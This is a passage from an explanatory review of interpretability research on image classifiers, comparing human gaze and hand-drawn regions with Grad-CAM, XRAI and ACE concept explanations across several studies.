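Müller and colleagues had expected the regions people looked at, at least in the pointing task, to match the network's more closely than the regions people drew, because context guides eye movements and people may leave it out when they select regions by hand. But people can use context without looking directly at it, as when a coastline helps someone find a lighthouse. The team had also discarded fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds, which people use to get their bearings in a scene.

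The polygon task also let people include more context than ranking superpixels did. The combined drawings covered on average 14 per cent of an object picture, 74 per cent of an indoor scene and 61 per cent of a landscape. Gaze covered 11, 19 and 23 per cent respectively. These totals include every place that any participant marked, so they reflect disagreement between participants as well as loose outlines.

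People may also treat some apparent distractions as evidence of what a scene is. When an office contained a person, participants always looked at that person, which could be habit. But they also included people in their drawings, which suggests they thought a person helped to identify the office.

### Why landscapes gave low overlap

No single part of a desert picture shows that it is a desert. Some participants outlined nearly all the sand, and others outlined an arbitrary patch. Suppose 15 of the 25 outline all of it and the other 10 each pick a small patch. Every sand pixel then scores at least 15, and pixels inside the patches score 16 or more. The top 5 per cent of pixels comes mostly from those patches, even though most participants thought all the sand mattered.

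People's fixations were scattered across the landscape and drawn towards the centre, even when nothing informative was there. Grad-CAM usually marked one area and did not favour the centre. Both tended to pick out the horizon and objects such as farm machinery, which may be why gaze scored slightly above chance.

The correlation between the maps from drawing and Grad-CAM, however, was 0.55 for both landscapes and objects. Two maps can both give the ground more weight than the sky and still have their peaks in different places, so the low similarity for landscapes applies only to the most important 5 per cent.

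Müller and colleagues considered whether drawing correlates well with Grad-CAM just because both assign some importance to most of the picture, whereas gaze leaves more than 60 per cent of it blank. They rejected this explanation because drawing and gaze correlated better for indoor scenes and landscapes than for objects, even though the areas they covered differed more for those scenes. Broad coverage therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may still raise the correlations somewhat.

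The task changes which regions people choose much more for landscapes, such as deserts, than for objects, such as lighthouses. For landscapes, the regions from spontaneous gaze and from drawing had a Dice score of only 0.17, even though the same people were looking at the same pictures. That is close to the score of 0.13 between gaze and Grad-CAM. For objects, people's drawings had a score of 0.57 with their own gaze and 0.53 with Grad-CAM, which suggests that an object has something close to a single human-meaningful region.

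The results seem to depend on whether one limited area is enough to identify the class, rather than on whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Dining rooms gave results like those for lighthouses, because people concentrated on the table, while offices gave results like those for landscapes.

The regions from the two gaze tasks were the most similar for every type of picture, so asking people to look at the relevant parts changed little. The fixed order of the tasks may have contributed, since participants had already seen every picture when they began gaze-pointing and could return to the same spots. The experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of familiarity.

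### Telling similar birds apart

The available answers also affect where people need to look. With six very different classes, people can rule out a desert and a lighthouse as soon as they see a person at a desk. Müller and colleagues point out that people would have had to look for finer details if the choices had been an office, a home office, a computer lab and a computer shop.

In *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave participants a difficult choice between similar bird species, using photographs of 200 species. Participants who knew little about birds first compared pictures of two species, such as a barn swallow and a tree swallow, for as long as they liked. They then saw another photograph of one of the two for three seconds and chose the species while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Each of the 11,788 photographs was viewed by five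 of the 25 participants.

A bear and a horse differ in so many ways that two people can tell them apart by looking at entirely different places. But if two birds differ mainly in throat colour, looking at the wing doesn't help. Comparing the pair first shows participants which difference to look for, and the three-second limit leaves little time to explore anything else.

Rong and colleagues checked whether people found the deciding feature by using a list of 312 attributes, such as a brown wing, that came with the photographs. They grouped the attributes into seven body parts, counted how often each part differed between the two species, and treated the part with the most differences as the most distinctive. They then assigned every fixation to the nearest body part and added up the viewing times. People looked longest at the most distinctive part in 84.4 per cent of the photographs, and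 it was among the two parts they viewed longest in 93.6 per cent.

The 14 per cent success rate expected from choosing one of the seven parts at random is probably too low a baseline. The researchers added up differences without adjusting for how many attributes each part had, so parts with more attributes had an advantage. Someone who always looked at one of those parts could score well without finding the difference.

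A second test supports the result. Rong and colleagues blacked out all but the most important 5 per cent of each photograph and trained a new ResNet-50 on what remained. It reached 81 per cent accuracy with regions chosen by gaze and around 70 per cent with regions chosen by attribution methods, compared with about 86 per cent for a network trained on whole photographs. The regions people looked at evidently contained a lot of information about the species. But the network may also have learned from the position of the visible patch, because participants looked at different body parts for different pairs.

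Gaze also differed from what the original network used. In one photograph, people looked mostly at white feathers on a black wing, while the network relied most on the bird's yellow head. Of the four methods tested, Grad-CAM was the most similar to gaze, with a correlation of 0.57. Müller and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.31, between spontaneous gaze and Grad-CAM for objects. The fine distinction may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies used different networks and turned fixations into maps differently.

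The participants and the network also had different tasks, which more careful eye tracking would not change. The participants had to tell a bird from one other species, while the network had to tell it from 199. A yellow head may rule out most of those 199 even if it doesn't distinguish the bird from its closest lookalike.

Rong and colleagues report that a network trained with human gaze focused on the feet of a Caspian tern and misclassified the bird. The feet distinguish a Caspian tern from a common tern, but distinguishing it from an elegant tern requires looking at the beak.

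### When people already know the answer

In another kind of task, the experimenter names the class and asks people where it is. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of seven artworks that they considered relevant to a given label, such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary". They then ranked seven heat maps by how well the maps reflected those regions. Someone given the label "Virgin Mary" can simply outline the figure, while someone who has to identify her might rely on a halo or the child in her arms.

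With AI-generated images, people may be asked to mark what shows that an image is fake instead of what identifies its subject. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 12 annotators outline visible errors in images from 13 generators. The errors included warped edges, unnatural textures, misshapen objects and violations of physical laws. Each image went through three rounds with different annotators to reduce missed errors, and the final dataset contained 3,035 annotated images.

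Xiao and colleagues then compared the outlines with heat maps from seven existing detectors, networks that classify images as real or fake. They made the heat maps with Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, a relevance map for transformers, and a sliding patch for detectors that judge an image piece by piece. The heat maps matched the outlined errors only weakly. FatFormer responded mostly to smooth backgrounds, while DRCT-CLIP responded to scattered spots, especially edges.

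Poor heat maps could explain this, but evidence that doesn't depend on heat maps suggests that the detectors make little use of the errors people see. Their accuracy had no significant relation to how much of an image the errors covered, and it wasn't consistently higher on images with visible errors than on images without them. Some detectors are designed to detect other clues, such as the faint traces a generator leaves when it enlarges an image.

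The human map in this study records all the errors annotators found in images that were chosen because they were fake. Someone deciding whether a picture is real might stop looking after noticing a six-fingered hand. If a detector also relied only on that hand, its map would overlap poorly with a human map that included a warped window and a misplaced shadow as well.

### What a human map needs to state

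A human map can serve as a standard only for the question people were answering when they made it. The description of a map should therefore give the exact instruction, including whether people had to find the most important region or every relevant one, and whether they were choosing for themselves or to help someone else. It should also state whether they knew the label and which other answers were possible. If a network chooses among 200 species and people choose between two, they may choose different regions even if both use the best available evidence.

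The description should also explain how the experimenters merged people's answers and how large an area they kept, because discarding the rest can make a desert map look much more definite. It should report how well the human maps agree with one another, preferably across tasks as well as people. A Dice score of 0.53 between human and network maps is close to the human level when maps from two human tasks agree at 0.57, but would be far below it if they agreed at 0.9.

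Müller and colleagues recommend asking people to draw the relevant region when it is unambiguous, and tracking their eyes when it isn't, because gaze maps then vary less between people than drawn ones. However, gaze maps can also agree because people share a habit of looking at the centre of an image, so consistent maps aren't necessarily correct. If the aim is to find out how similar people are to the network, choosing the task that brings them closest to it would be circular, a problem that a recognition test avoids.

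## Recognising an image from five per cent of it

In a recognition test, people see one region alone, so the test measures how useful the region is without comparing it to another map. Müller and colleagues ran such a test in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, then gave the same segments to the network whose decisions the attribution methods had explained.

They wanted to explain two results that seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues had found that people sometimes recognise objects sooner from a network's regions than from other people's. Rong and colleagues had found that a network classifies birds better from regions people looked at than from regions that attribution methods chose. Taken literally, these results imply that people and networks each do better with the other's regions. But the two studies used different pictures, attribution methods and human tasks, and neither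 gave the same segments to both people and a network.

### Four segments from each photograph

Müller and colleagues reused the 60 photographs from their earlier experiment, ten for each of six classes. They come from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The team preferred it to ImageNet because its pictures show whole scenes as well as single objects, and because their resolution is high enough that even a small piece is sharp.

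The team took four segments from each photograph, each covering 5 per cent of the image. One was based on the earlier participants' deliberate gaze, one on their drawings, one on Grad-CAM and one on XRAI. The team again applied these two attribution methods to its ResNet-152.

Müller and colleagues expected people to do better with the human segments. Zhang and colleagues had blamed the weakness of human rankings on missing context, but the gaze and drawing maps in the earlier experiment included plenty of context. Müller and colleagues expected the largest differences indoors, where offices and dining rooms both contain tables and chairs, and no differences for landscapes, where different patches of sand, for example, are about equally informative.

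### Matching a segment to a label

In each trial, participants saw a label such as "desert" for one second and then a segment. They pressed one key if the segment matched the label and another if it didn't, as quickly and accurately as they could. Half the labels were right, so someone guessing would be wrong in about 50 per cent of trials.

Each of the 24 participants saw all 240 segments in four blocks, one for each kind of segment. None of them had helped to make the segments. Each participant saw the blocks in a different one of the 24 possible orders, so practice and tiredness affected all four kinds equally on average. Participants were told that the experiment was about explainable AI but not that people had made half of the segments, so they had no obvious reason to favour human work.

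A weakness of the first experiment was that the computer drew wrong labels at random from the other five classes, only one of which was of the same type as the picture. In about four out of five trials with a wrong label, participants could therefore answer without recognising the segment. For example, someone who can't tell what a dark square shows can still rule out a desert. When Müller and colleagues analysed the trials with wrong labels separately, participants did very well with every kind of segment.

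In the second experiment, with 24 new participants, the wrong label was always the other class of the same type. A lighthouse segment could follow the label "windmill" but not "office". Participants now needed a detail that distinguishes the two classes, so general impressions such as "outdoors" or "yellow" were much less useful.

### How people did

The table gives the error rate and the average response time for each combination.

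| Experiment and segment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: gaze | 3.1% / 881 ms | 4.9% / 980 ms | 10.0% / 1,006 ms |
| 1: drawing | 4.2% / 850 ms | 4.9% / 985 ms | 12.1% / 974 ms |
| 1: Grad-CAM | 11.9% / 980 ms | 5.4% / 938 ms | 11.3% / 987 ms |
| 1: XRAI | 9.2% / 962 ms | 12.5% / 1,210 ms | 17.9% / 1,141 ms |
| 2: gaze | 4.0% / 900 ms | 6.2% / 1,026 ms | 12.9% / 1,014 ms |
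| 2: drawing | 4.2% / 828 ms | 9.0% / 995 ms | 10.4% / 947 ms |
| 2: Grad-CAM | 15.0% / 1,059 ms | 6.0% / 976 ms | 15.0% / 1,002 ms |
| 2: XRAI | 7.5% / 947 ms | 16.2% / 1,292 ms | 19.4% / 1,088 ms |

People did well when shown only 5 per cent of an image. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise a segment, about half of those guesses would be right, so the share of unrecognised segments would be about twice the error rate. On that assumption, participants in the second experiment failed to recognise about 8 per cent of the object segments from gaze and 30 per cent of those from Grad-CAM.

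The human segments were the easiest to recognise overall. In the second experiment, participants made errors on 7.7 per cent of gaze segments and 7.8 per cent of drawing segments, compared with 12.0 per cent for Grad-CAM and 14.4 per cent for XRAI. Grad-CAM and XRAI did not differ significantly overall, but which of them led to more errors depended on the type of image. For objects, participants made more errors with Grad-CAM than with any other kind of segment, and they didn't do reliably worse with XRAI than with the human segments. For indoor scenes, XRAI's error rate rose to 16.2 per cent, while Grad-CAM's fell to 6.0 per cent, about the same as for gaze. Response times showed the same reversal, so participants weren't trading accuracy for speed.

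The reversal is less certain for landscapes. XRAI segments again had the most errors in both experiments, but in the second, Grad-CAM segments did not differ significantly from either XRAI or human segments. In the first experiment, Grad-CAM and XRAI also did not differ reliably on objects, perhaps because the easy wrong labels hid the difference.

For every type of picture, at least one attribution method produced segments on which people did not make reliably more errors than on human-drawn ones, but a user would need to know in advance which method that was. For objects, participants still answered 119 milliseconds faster with human-drawn segments than with XRAI's.

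These results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, whose guessers recognised more objects early on with one network's order than with the human order. Müller and colleagues think this is because their human segments contained more context. That may be true for indoor scenes, but it doesn't explain the results for objects, since the drawing segments for lighthouses showed little context and people still made few errors with them. The number of possible answers seems a better explanation. Someone choosing between "lighthouse" and "windmill" needs to see only a piece of the tower, but someone who has to name the object unaided may need to see the coast as well.

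### Why the two methods changed places

Grad-CAM and XRAI explained the same decisions of the same network, so the reversal must come from how each method turns the network's calculations into a region.

XRAI builds its region from even-coloured patches. A pale tower against the sky may consist of only a few of these, so XRAI can select much of the building and little else. In a room, a patch is more likely to be a chair seat or a table leg, which appear in both offices and dining rooms. In wheat fields, XRAI sometimes selected a tree. Müller and colleagues suggest that the problem had gone unnoticed because Kapishnikov and colleagues tested XRAI on ImageNet, where most pictures centre on one object.

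On Grad-CAM's coarse grid, a 5 per cent segment has the area of about ten cells. A blob of that size on a dining table covers several dishes, which shows what kind of room it is. On a lighthouse, the blob often sat too low to include the top. The base of a lighthouse can look much like the base of a windmill, and participants in the second experiment had to tell lighthouses from windmills.

Grad-CAM segments made recognition harder on most object pictures, and XRAI segments did so on most indoor ones. XRAI's slight disadvantage on objects, however, came from only two of the 20 pictures. Guessing on two pictures out of 20 raises the average error rate by nearly five percentage points, which is more than the gap between XRAI and the human segments. For landscapes, performance varied a lot from picture to picture with all four kinds of segment.

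In the second experiment, Grad-CAM segments did worst relative to drawings on objects, the category where the two had overlapped most in the team's earlier experiment. They caused 10.8 percentage points more errors than drawings on objects and 4.6 points more on landscapes, where overlap had been lowest. On indoor scenes, they caused 3 points fewer. Even if Grad-CAM and people share half of a region on a lighthouse, the other half can include the lamp room, the part that matters most, whereas two patches of desert sand can be equally useful without overlapping at all.

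### Ratings followed performance

The sessions were shorter than planned, so Müller and colleagues added a rating task at the end. Thirty-two participants, seven from the first experiment and 25 from the second, saw all 240 segments again in random order, each next to its correct label. They rated how well each segment depicted the category, from 1 ("very poorly") to 10 ("very well").

As with performance, the order of the methods in the ratings changed with the type of image. For objects, drawing segments averaged 9.7, gaze 9.4, XRAI 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7. For indoor scenes, Grad-CAM averaged 7.2, gaze 7.0, drawing 6.8 and XRAI 4.5. For landscapes, gaze averaged 7.2, drawing and Grad-CAM both 7.0, and XRAI 5.7.

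The 12 average ratings have a correlation of −0.79 with the 12 error rates from the second experiment and −0.92 with the response times. Müller and colleagues warn that such correlations can mislead when they combine different types of picture, because one type may be both easier and better liked than another. Subtracting each type's average first strengthens the correlation with the error rates to −0.96. Within a type of picture, then, people's ratings were a good guide to which kind of segment they could use. These results are based on averages over 20 pictures and provide little evidence about single pictures, for which error rates varied much more than ratings.

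The ratings were a poorer guide to errors across types. In the second experiment, people made errors on 14.4 per cent of landscape segments and 9.4 per cent of indoor ones, yet they rated landscapes slightly higher, at 6.7 compared with 6.4. Seeing the correct label may have caused this, because the same patch of yellow ground can look like a good piece of wheat field to someone who has just read "wheat field" and a good piece of desert to someone who has just read "desert".

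Ratings also separated the kinds of segment more sharply than performance did. Müller and colleagues measured the size of each effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors. For the effect of picture type on one method's success, it was 0.87 in the ratings, 0.50 in the response times and 0.32 in the error rates. Ratings are therefore an efficient way to compare methods when people know what they need. The participants knew this because they had just spent about 20 minutes trying to recognise the same segments, and people without that experience might rate them differently.

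### The network on the same segments

Müller and colleagues then fed the 240 masked pictures to the ResNet-152. They recorded its top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right class was among its five highest-scoring classes, and the share of its confidence that went to the right class. Random guessing among the 365 classes would give a top-5 accuracy of 0.014 and an average confidence of 0.003. On whole photographs from all classes, the network's top-5 accuracy was 0.85.

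They expected the network to do best with the Grad-CAM and XRAI segments, because both methods had used the same network to produce them. The table shows top-5 accuracy followed by confidence in the right class.

| Segment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 0.80 / 0.238 | 0.00 / 0.001 | 0.15 / 0.012 |
| XRAI | 0.50 / 0.161 | 0.00 / 0.002 | 0.00 / 0.008 |
| Gaze | 0.35 / 0.047 | 0.00 / 0.000 | 0.05 / 0.007 |
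| Grad-CAM | 0.30 / 0.046 | 0.00 / 0.001 | 0.15 / 0.013 |

The network did best with the regions people had drawn. It listed the right class for 16 of 20 pictures when shown the drawn part of a lighthouse or windmill, compared with 10 for XRAI's regions and 6 for Grad-CAM's. It got only 7 right from the gaze segments, although people had done as well with those as with the drawn regions.

This result shows that a high-ranking area on an attribution map isn't necessarily a good choice for finding a small region that suffices. It doesn't prove that the two methods misrepresented the network. Grad-CAM estimates which areas raise the score while the whole picture is visible, and an area can do that without being enough by itself.

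Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the network largely agreed about the two attribution methods, because both did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. The evidence for the network is thin, since it recognised ten object pictures with XRAI against six with Grad-CAM, and three landscapes with Grad-CAM against none with XRAI. Indoors, where people had by far the most trouble with XRAI, the network recognised nothing from any segment, so its results there can't be used to test the agreement.

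The network also had a much harder task. People only had to decide whether one label fitted, and in the second experiment they knew there were two candidates. The network had to place "office" among the top five of 365 classes, many of them other kinds of room. Its zero for indoor scenes therefore doesn't show that people extract more from the same pixels. Checking whether the network scored "office" higher than "dining room" would match the human task more closely.

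### Larger segments

Because the network did so badly at 5 per cent, the team enlarged the segments in steps of 5 percentage points up to half of the picture. This made indoor scenes and landscapes much easier for the network to recognise. Indoors, XRAI overtook every other kind of segment at about 25 per cent of the area and reached a top-5 accuracy of 0.9 above 30 per cent. Grad-CAM stayed behind XRAI at every size, with drawings in between. People shown the small indoor segments had done best with Grad-CAM and worst with XRAI. Nobody tested people on the larger segments, though, and they may well recognise a chair seat once they can see the desk next to it.

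The four kinds of segment performed more similarly for landscapes. Grad-CAM did slightly better than XRAI and drawings, drawings stopped improving at about 30 per cent, and gaze came last throughout.

On objects, the network got worse as the segments grew. The decline for the human segments is hard to interpret, because pictures dropped out once a larger segment would have included places that nobody had marked. At 10 per cent of the area, only five of the 20 gaze segments and 12 of the drawing segments were left. XRAI ranks the whole picture, so all 20 of its segments remained, and the network's performance still declined as they grew. Müller and colleagues infer that areas outside the object tended to harm classification. Perhaps sea and rocks support other classes of scene more than they support "lighthouse".

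These results show that segment size affects what a study can conclude. A study using only 30 per cent segments would have concluded that XRAI is the best method for indoor scenes, and one using only 5 per cent segments would have had no network results for those scenes.

### Why gaze segments served people but not the network

Gaze and drawing segments shared much of their content, and people did about equally well with both. Müller and colleagues therefore suspect that the form of the gaze segments made them hard for the network to classify. A gaze segment is often a set of separate blobs with sharp edges. People can ignore the black gaps between the blobs, but pictures with such gaps are unlike the ones a network is trained on.

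This would also explain why gaze did well in other studies. Rong and colleagues' participants looked mostly at one small feature of a bird, so the regions were more compact, and the network that classified those regions had been trained on masked pictures.

But the explanation doesn't fit the images where the difference appeared. Müller and colleagues describe gaze as broadly scattered mainly in indoor scenes and landscapes, where the network did badly with every kind of segment. Nearly all of the difference between gaze and drawings came from images of objects, where people had concentrated their gaze on the building.

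Another possibility is that outlines matter. The network did best on objects when the segments came from drawings or XRAI, which tend to follow the edge of the building. It did worst with segments from gaze and Grad-CAM, which are soft blobs whose borders are unrelated to the object's shape. When a mask follows the edge of a lighthouse, the visible area is shaped like a lighthouse, and the network may use that shape. This would explain why the network did as badly with Grad-CAM as with gaze, although Grad-CAM segments are usually connected. It doesn't explain why people did well with gaze and badly with Grad-CAM, but their results seem to have depended on the position of the blob.

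The segments may also differ in content more than Müller and colleagues assume. For objects, about two-fifths of the average gaze segment lay outside the drawing segment. A person may be able to recognise a tower without that part, while the network needs it.

Müller and colleagues propose two tests. The first is to place a soft disc around each important pixel in an attribution method's output, so that it has the same form as gaze, and see whether the network's accuracy drops. The second is to show gaze as a gradual change in brightness instead of a mask with hard edges. If the blobs and edges are the problem, the network should do much better with gaze shown this way. To test the effect of outlines, one could cut every segment into the same shape, such as a circle around its most important point.

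### Human gaze and an object detector

Müller and colleagues cite *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), in which human gaze reflected a network's decisions better than attribution maps did. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained the network, YOLO-v5s, on 69,400 images of road traffic to draw a box around every vehicle and person in a picture. Then 49 people searched 160 new traffic images for cars, trucks and buses while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and 27 others did the same with a second set of 160.

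To measure faithfulness, Liu and colleagues revealed a blacked-out picture step by step, starting with the areas that a map ranked highest, and recorded how the detector's confidence rose. In a second test, they replaced the highest-ranked areas of the full picture with random colours and recorded how the confidence fell. The human gaze maps scored higher than all the attribution maps in the first test. They also caused the larger fall by the end of the second, although an attribution method did better over the first few steps.

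This result is surprising because the people knew nothing about how the detector worked. Liu and colleagues infer that the detector uses much the same features as people and that existing attribution methods describe those features badly. The second claim is well supported. Grad-CAM averages its gradients over the whole picture, which discards information about location that matters for detection, and the maps marked many places unrelated to any vehicle. The first claim is less certain. People looking for vehicles look at vehicles, and a detector's confidence in a car must depend largely on the pixels of that car. A map that coloured in every vehicle would probably do well too, without showing which features of a vehicle the detector uses.

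The result also doesn't carry over to image classifiers. In a longer paper, *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023), the same team repeated the tests with two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, on 144 ImageNet pictures. One set of gaze maps came from people naming the object aloud, and another from people typing an explanation of the label as if for a young child. Grad-CAM was more faithful than either kind of gaze map. Gaze during explaining was more faithful than gaze during naming, perhaps because people can stop looking once they have seen enough to name an object but look for everything relevant when explaining it.

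Liu and colleagues then built an attribution method that, like Grad-CAM, combines feature maps and gradients. It adds eight adjustable numbers that determine how much weight positive and negative values get and how strongly the map is smoothed. They tuned these numbers to make the maps as similar as possible to human gaze. The maps became more human-like for both detectors and classifiers. They also became more faithful to the network on most measures for the detectors, but slightly less faithful in most cases for the classifiers.

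Even for detectors, an explanation's similarity to human gaze was a weak sign of its faithfulness in any single picture. In the uncovering test, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness across pictures was 0.18 for YOLO-v5s and 0.09 for a second detector, Faster R-CNN. In the removal test, it was about zero for both.

Müller and colleagues' network results are therefore only loosely related to those for the detector. Their network was a classifier, and it did about as badly with gaze as with Grad-CAM. It did better with the drawn regions than with the regions the methods produced.

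The regions people mark in an image can matter to a classifier without being the ones that matter most. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) tested this with a ResNet-50 that classified photographs by their composition. Blurring the marked regions, or filling them with the picture's average colour, lowered the network's score for the class much more than doing the same to random regions of equal size. Altering regions predicted by another network lowered the score even more, although those regions matched the human ones less well. Part of this further drop may be due to size, since larger masks can remove more evidence.

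### How far the results reach

Müller and colleagues used one network and two attribution methods, and both choices probably affect the outcome. In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compared maps from several networks and attribution methods with six human measures, including eye fixations and ratings of how recognisable small patches are. The choice of attribution method accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in how well the maps matched the human measures, the network's design for 25 per cent and the training pictures for 1.5 per cent.

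Langlois and colleagues also found that people who had to respond quickly classified pictures more easily when a network's map determined which parts stayed visible than when a control mask did. Masking pictures according to human maps affected the networks' recognition too. The human measures covered only 25 pictures, but the result makes it less likely that ResNet-152 is the only network whose regions are useful to people.

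The best method can also change with the network. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) compared human-marked regions with attribution maps for several networks that detect artificial pictures, and the method that best matched the human-marked regions differed between detectors. Grad-CAM's trouble with lighthouses may therefore be partly due to this ResNet-152 and its training, and Grad-CAM might mark the top of the tower if applied to a different network.

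The choice of pictures is a more serious limit. There were 20 of each type, from only two classes. Lighthouses and windmills are both tall buildings that are easiest to recognise from the top, so a method that tends to mark the lower half is bound to do badly. Grad-CAM might have done as well as XRAI on objects that are equally easy to recognise from any part. XRAI might also have done well indoors if the rooms had included kitchens, because a stove is enough to identify a kitchen. The statistical tests treat only the participants as a sample, not the photographs. They therefore support the claim that other people would find these segments similarly hard, but they can't show that other objects and rooms would give the same result.

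Every participant also saw each photograph four times, once for each kind of segment. The order of the blocks evened out the effect of practice across the four kinds overall, but perhaps not within each type of picture. The four segments from one lighthouse often showed nearly the same view, while those from one office could show four different corners, so practice may have helped more with the lighthouse. Because participants saw the label first, they could look for something that ruled the label out, which isn't how people normally recognise a scene.

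The experiments had no random segments for comparison either. This matters most for landscapes, since any 5 per cent of a desert image might be enough to recognise the desert. Grad-CAM may have done fairly well on landscapes because it chose good regions, or only because most regions would have worked.

Müller and colleagues also left out a condition without a mask, because people would obviously do better with the whole picture than with a twentieth of it. Their experiments can therefore rank regions by how well people recognise an image from them, but they can't show whether a heat map helps someone who can already see the whole photograph. In two earlier studies that they review, people classified fully visible pictures no better with attribution maps than without them, whether the maps marked relevant or irrelevant areas.

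## Which machine-found segments people call meaningful

Each of the 5 per cent segments in Müller and colleagues' experiments came from a single photograph. Other researchers look for parts or textures that recur across a whole class, such as the wheels in pictures of police vans, and call each one a concept. Once a program has collected the concepts, people can judge whether they make sense.

An earlier method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), estimates how much a concept matters to a classifier's prediction of a class, but someone must supply labelled examples of the concept, and people may not think of the right concepts to test. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ACE, which finds candidate concepts automatically.

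### How ACE finds a concept

ACE works on one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues gave it 50 training photographs per class, and it divided each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments (superpixels), producing up to 7,250 segments per class. Small segments tend to contain a texture or a colour, and large ones an object or a big part of one.

The program then resizes every segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey, and runs it through the network, in this case Inception-V3. It records the segment's activations, the numbers that one of the later layers outputs. Two segments count as similar if their activations are close together. Earlier layers are better at matching textures and later ones at matching objects, so Ghorbani and colleagues chose one that does reasonably well at both.

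Next, ACE uses k-means, a standard procedure, to sort the segments into 25 clusters so that each segment lies near its cluster's average. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each average and discards clusters that are too rare. For example, it discards a cluster of similar-looking grass pieces from a single police-van photograph, because grass isn't typical of police vans.

Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and TCAV scores its influence on the class. A simple classifier learns to separate the cluster's activations from random ones, which gives a direction $v$ that leads towards the concept. For each picture $x$ in the set $X_c$ of pictures of class $c$, TCAV checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score $f_c$, which the network computes from the picture's activations $h(x)$:

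$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : \nabla f_c(h(x))\cdot v > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

Suppose there are only two activations and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). A picture counts if the dot product of its gradient and $v$ is positive, so one with the gradient (2, −1) counts because 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A picture with the gradient (1, −1) gives −0.2, so it doesn't count. If 45 of 50 pictures count, the concept scores 0.9. The score ignores the size of the rise, so a concept that helps slightly in every picture scores higher than one that helps a lot in half of them.

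### Finding the intruder, choosing and naming

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the results on people. In the intruder test, 30 participants saw six images at a time and tried to pick the one that differed conceptually from the rest. Fifteen questions used ACE's clusters, and 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand for an existing dataset. Participants found the intruder in 99 per cent of the ACE questions and 97 per cent of the hand-labelled ones; guessing would give 17 per cent.

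This test measures whether the segments in a cluster look more like each other than like something else. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test can't show which kind of concept is more coherent. The test is also easier when the intruder looks very different from the other segments, like a tyre among patches of sky. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a stricter version, where the intruder comes from the same class as the other images but a different concept.

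Even a correct answer doesn't reveal what the participant thought the concept was. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports a study of 72 people with similar tasks. In one of the paper's examples, the intruder is the only bird and also the only animal with a black coat, so participants can get it right by noticing either difference.

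In the choice test, 30 participants chose the more meaningful of two sets. One set was four segments from an ACE cluster, shown next to the photographs they came from, and the other was four random segments from the same class. Participants chose the cluster 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Coherence alone could produce this result in a test meant to measure meaning, because four matching patches of road look more orderly than four unrelated segments.

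The naming test is harder to pass this way. Participants used one word to describe the set they had chosen. On average, 56 per cent of them used the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent used one of the two most common words. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". They may well have seen the same thing and disagreed only about whether to name the part or the whole, so 56 per cent probably understates how much people agreed.

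On the other hand, the photographs next to the segments made naming easier. Nobody named the hand-labelled concepts, so there is no baseline for the 56 per cent. Everyone also had to give a word, whereas the later study of 72 people told participants to write "no pattern" if they couldn't name a concept, which makes it easier to tell real names from guesses.

### Why a cluster with a name may not matter to the network

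None of these tests involves the network's decisions. Asphalt appears in almost every police-van photograph, so it forms a coherent cluster that people can easily name, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that the word "Police" on the side of the van was important for the class and the asphalt wasn't.

For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them. People would easily recognise the jerseys, but few would choose them over the ball as the part that shows the picture is of basketball.

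ACE's importance scores seem to reflect what the network uses. On 1,000 new photographs, the network kept about 80 per cent of its original accuracy when shown only the five top-scoring concepts. Removing those concepts made it misclassify more than 80 per cent of the photographs it had classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues also scattered examples of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly, even though the object's parts were out of place.

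A network's concepts can also have different boundaries from people's. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three clusters with similarly high scores, where a person would probably see one concept, "ocean". A few clusters looked incoherent to Ghorbani and colleagues, perhaps because segments that are similar to the network don't always look similar to people. No incoherent cluster was among the five most important for any class, so coherence and importance tended to go together. But this applies only to cues that are recurring patches of pixels, because ACE can't find any others.

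Newer methods give more evidence that a concept's name and its importance to the classifier are separate. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on 500 ImageNet classes by removing each method's top concepts and measuring how far the network's performance fell. A higher score means a larger fall. The paper's own method, LAD, which ties every concept to a phrase such as "maple neck" from the start, scored 0.902. Two methods that don't name their concepts scored 0.939 and 0.545. The higher-scoring one, introduced in *FACE* (2025), adjusts its concepts until they reproduce the classifier's predictions, which probably matters more for this score than whether the concepts have names.

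### Concept vectors and dog breeds

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts without using segmentation. Their concept vectors are the directions in Inception-V3's activations along which ImageNet pictures vary most. They ranked these vectors by their effect on the score for each class. To show a concept to people, they kept roughly the fifth of each picture where it was most active and hid the rest.

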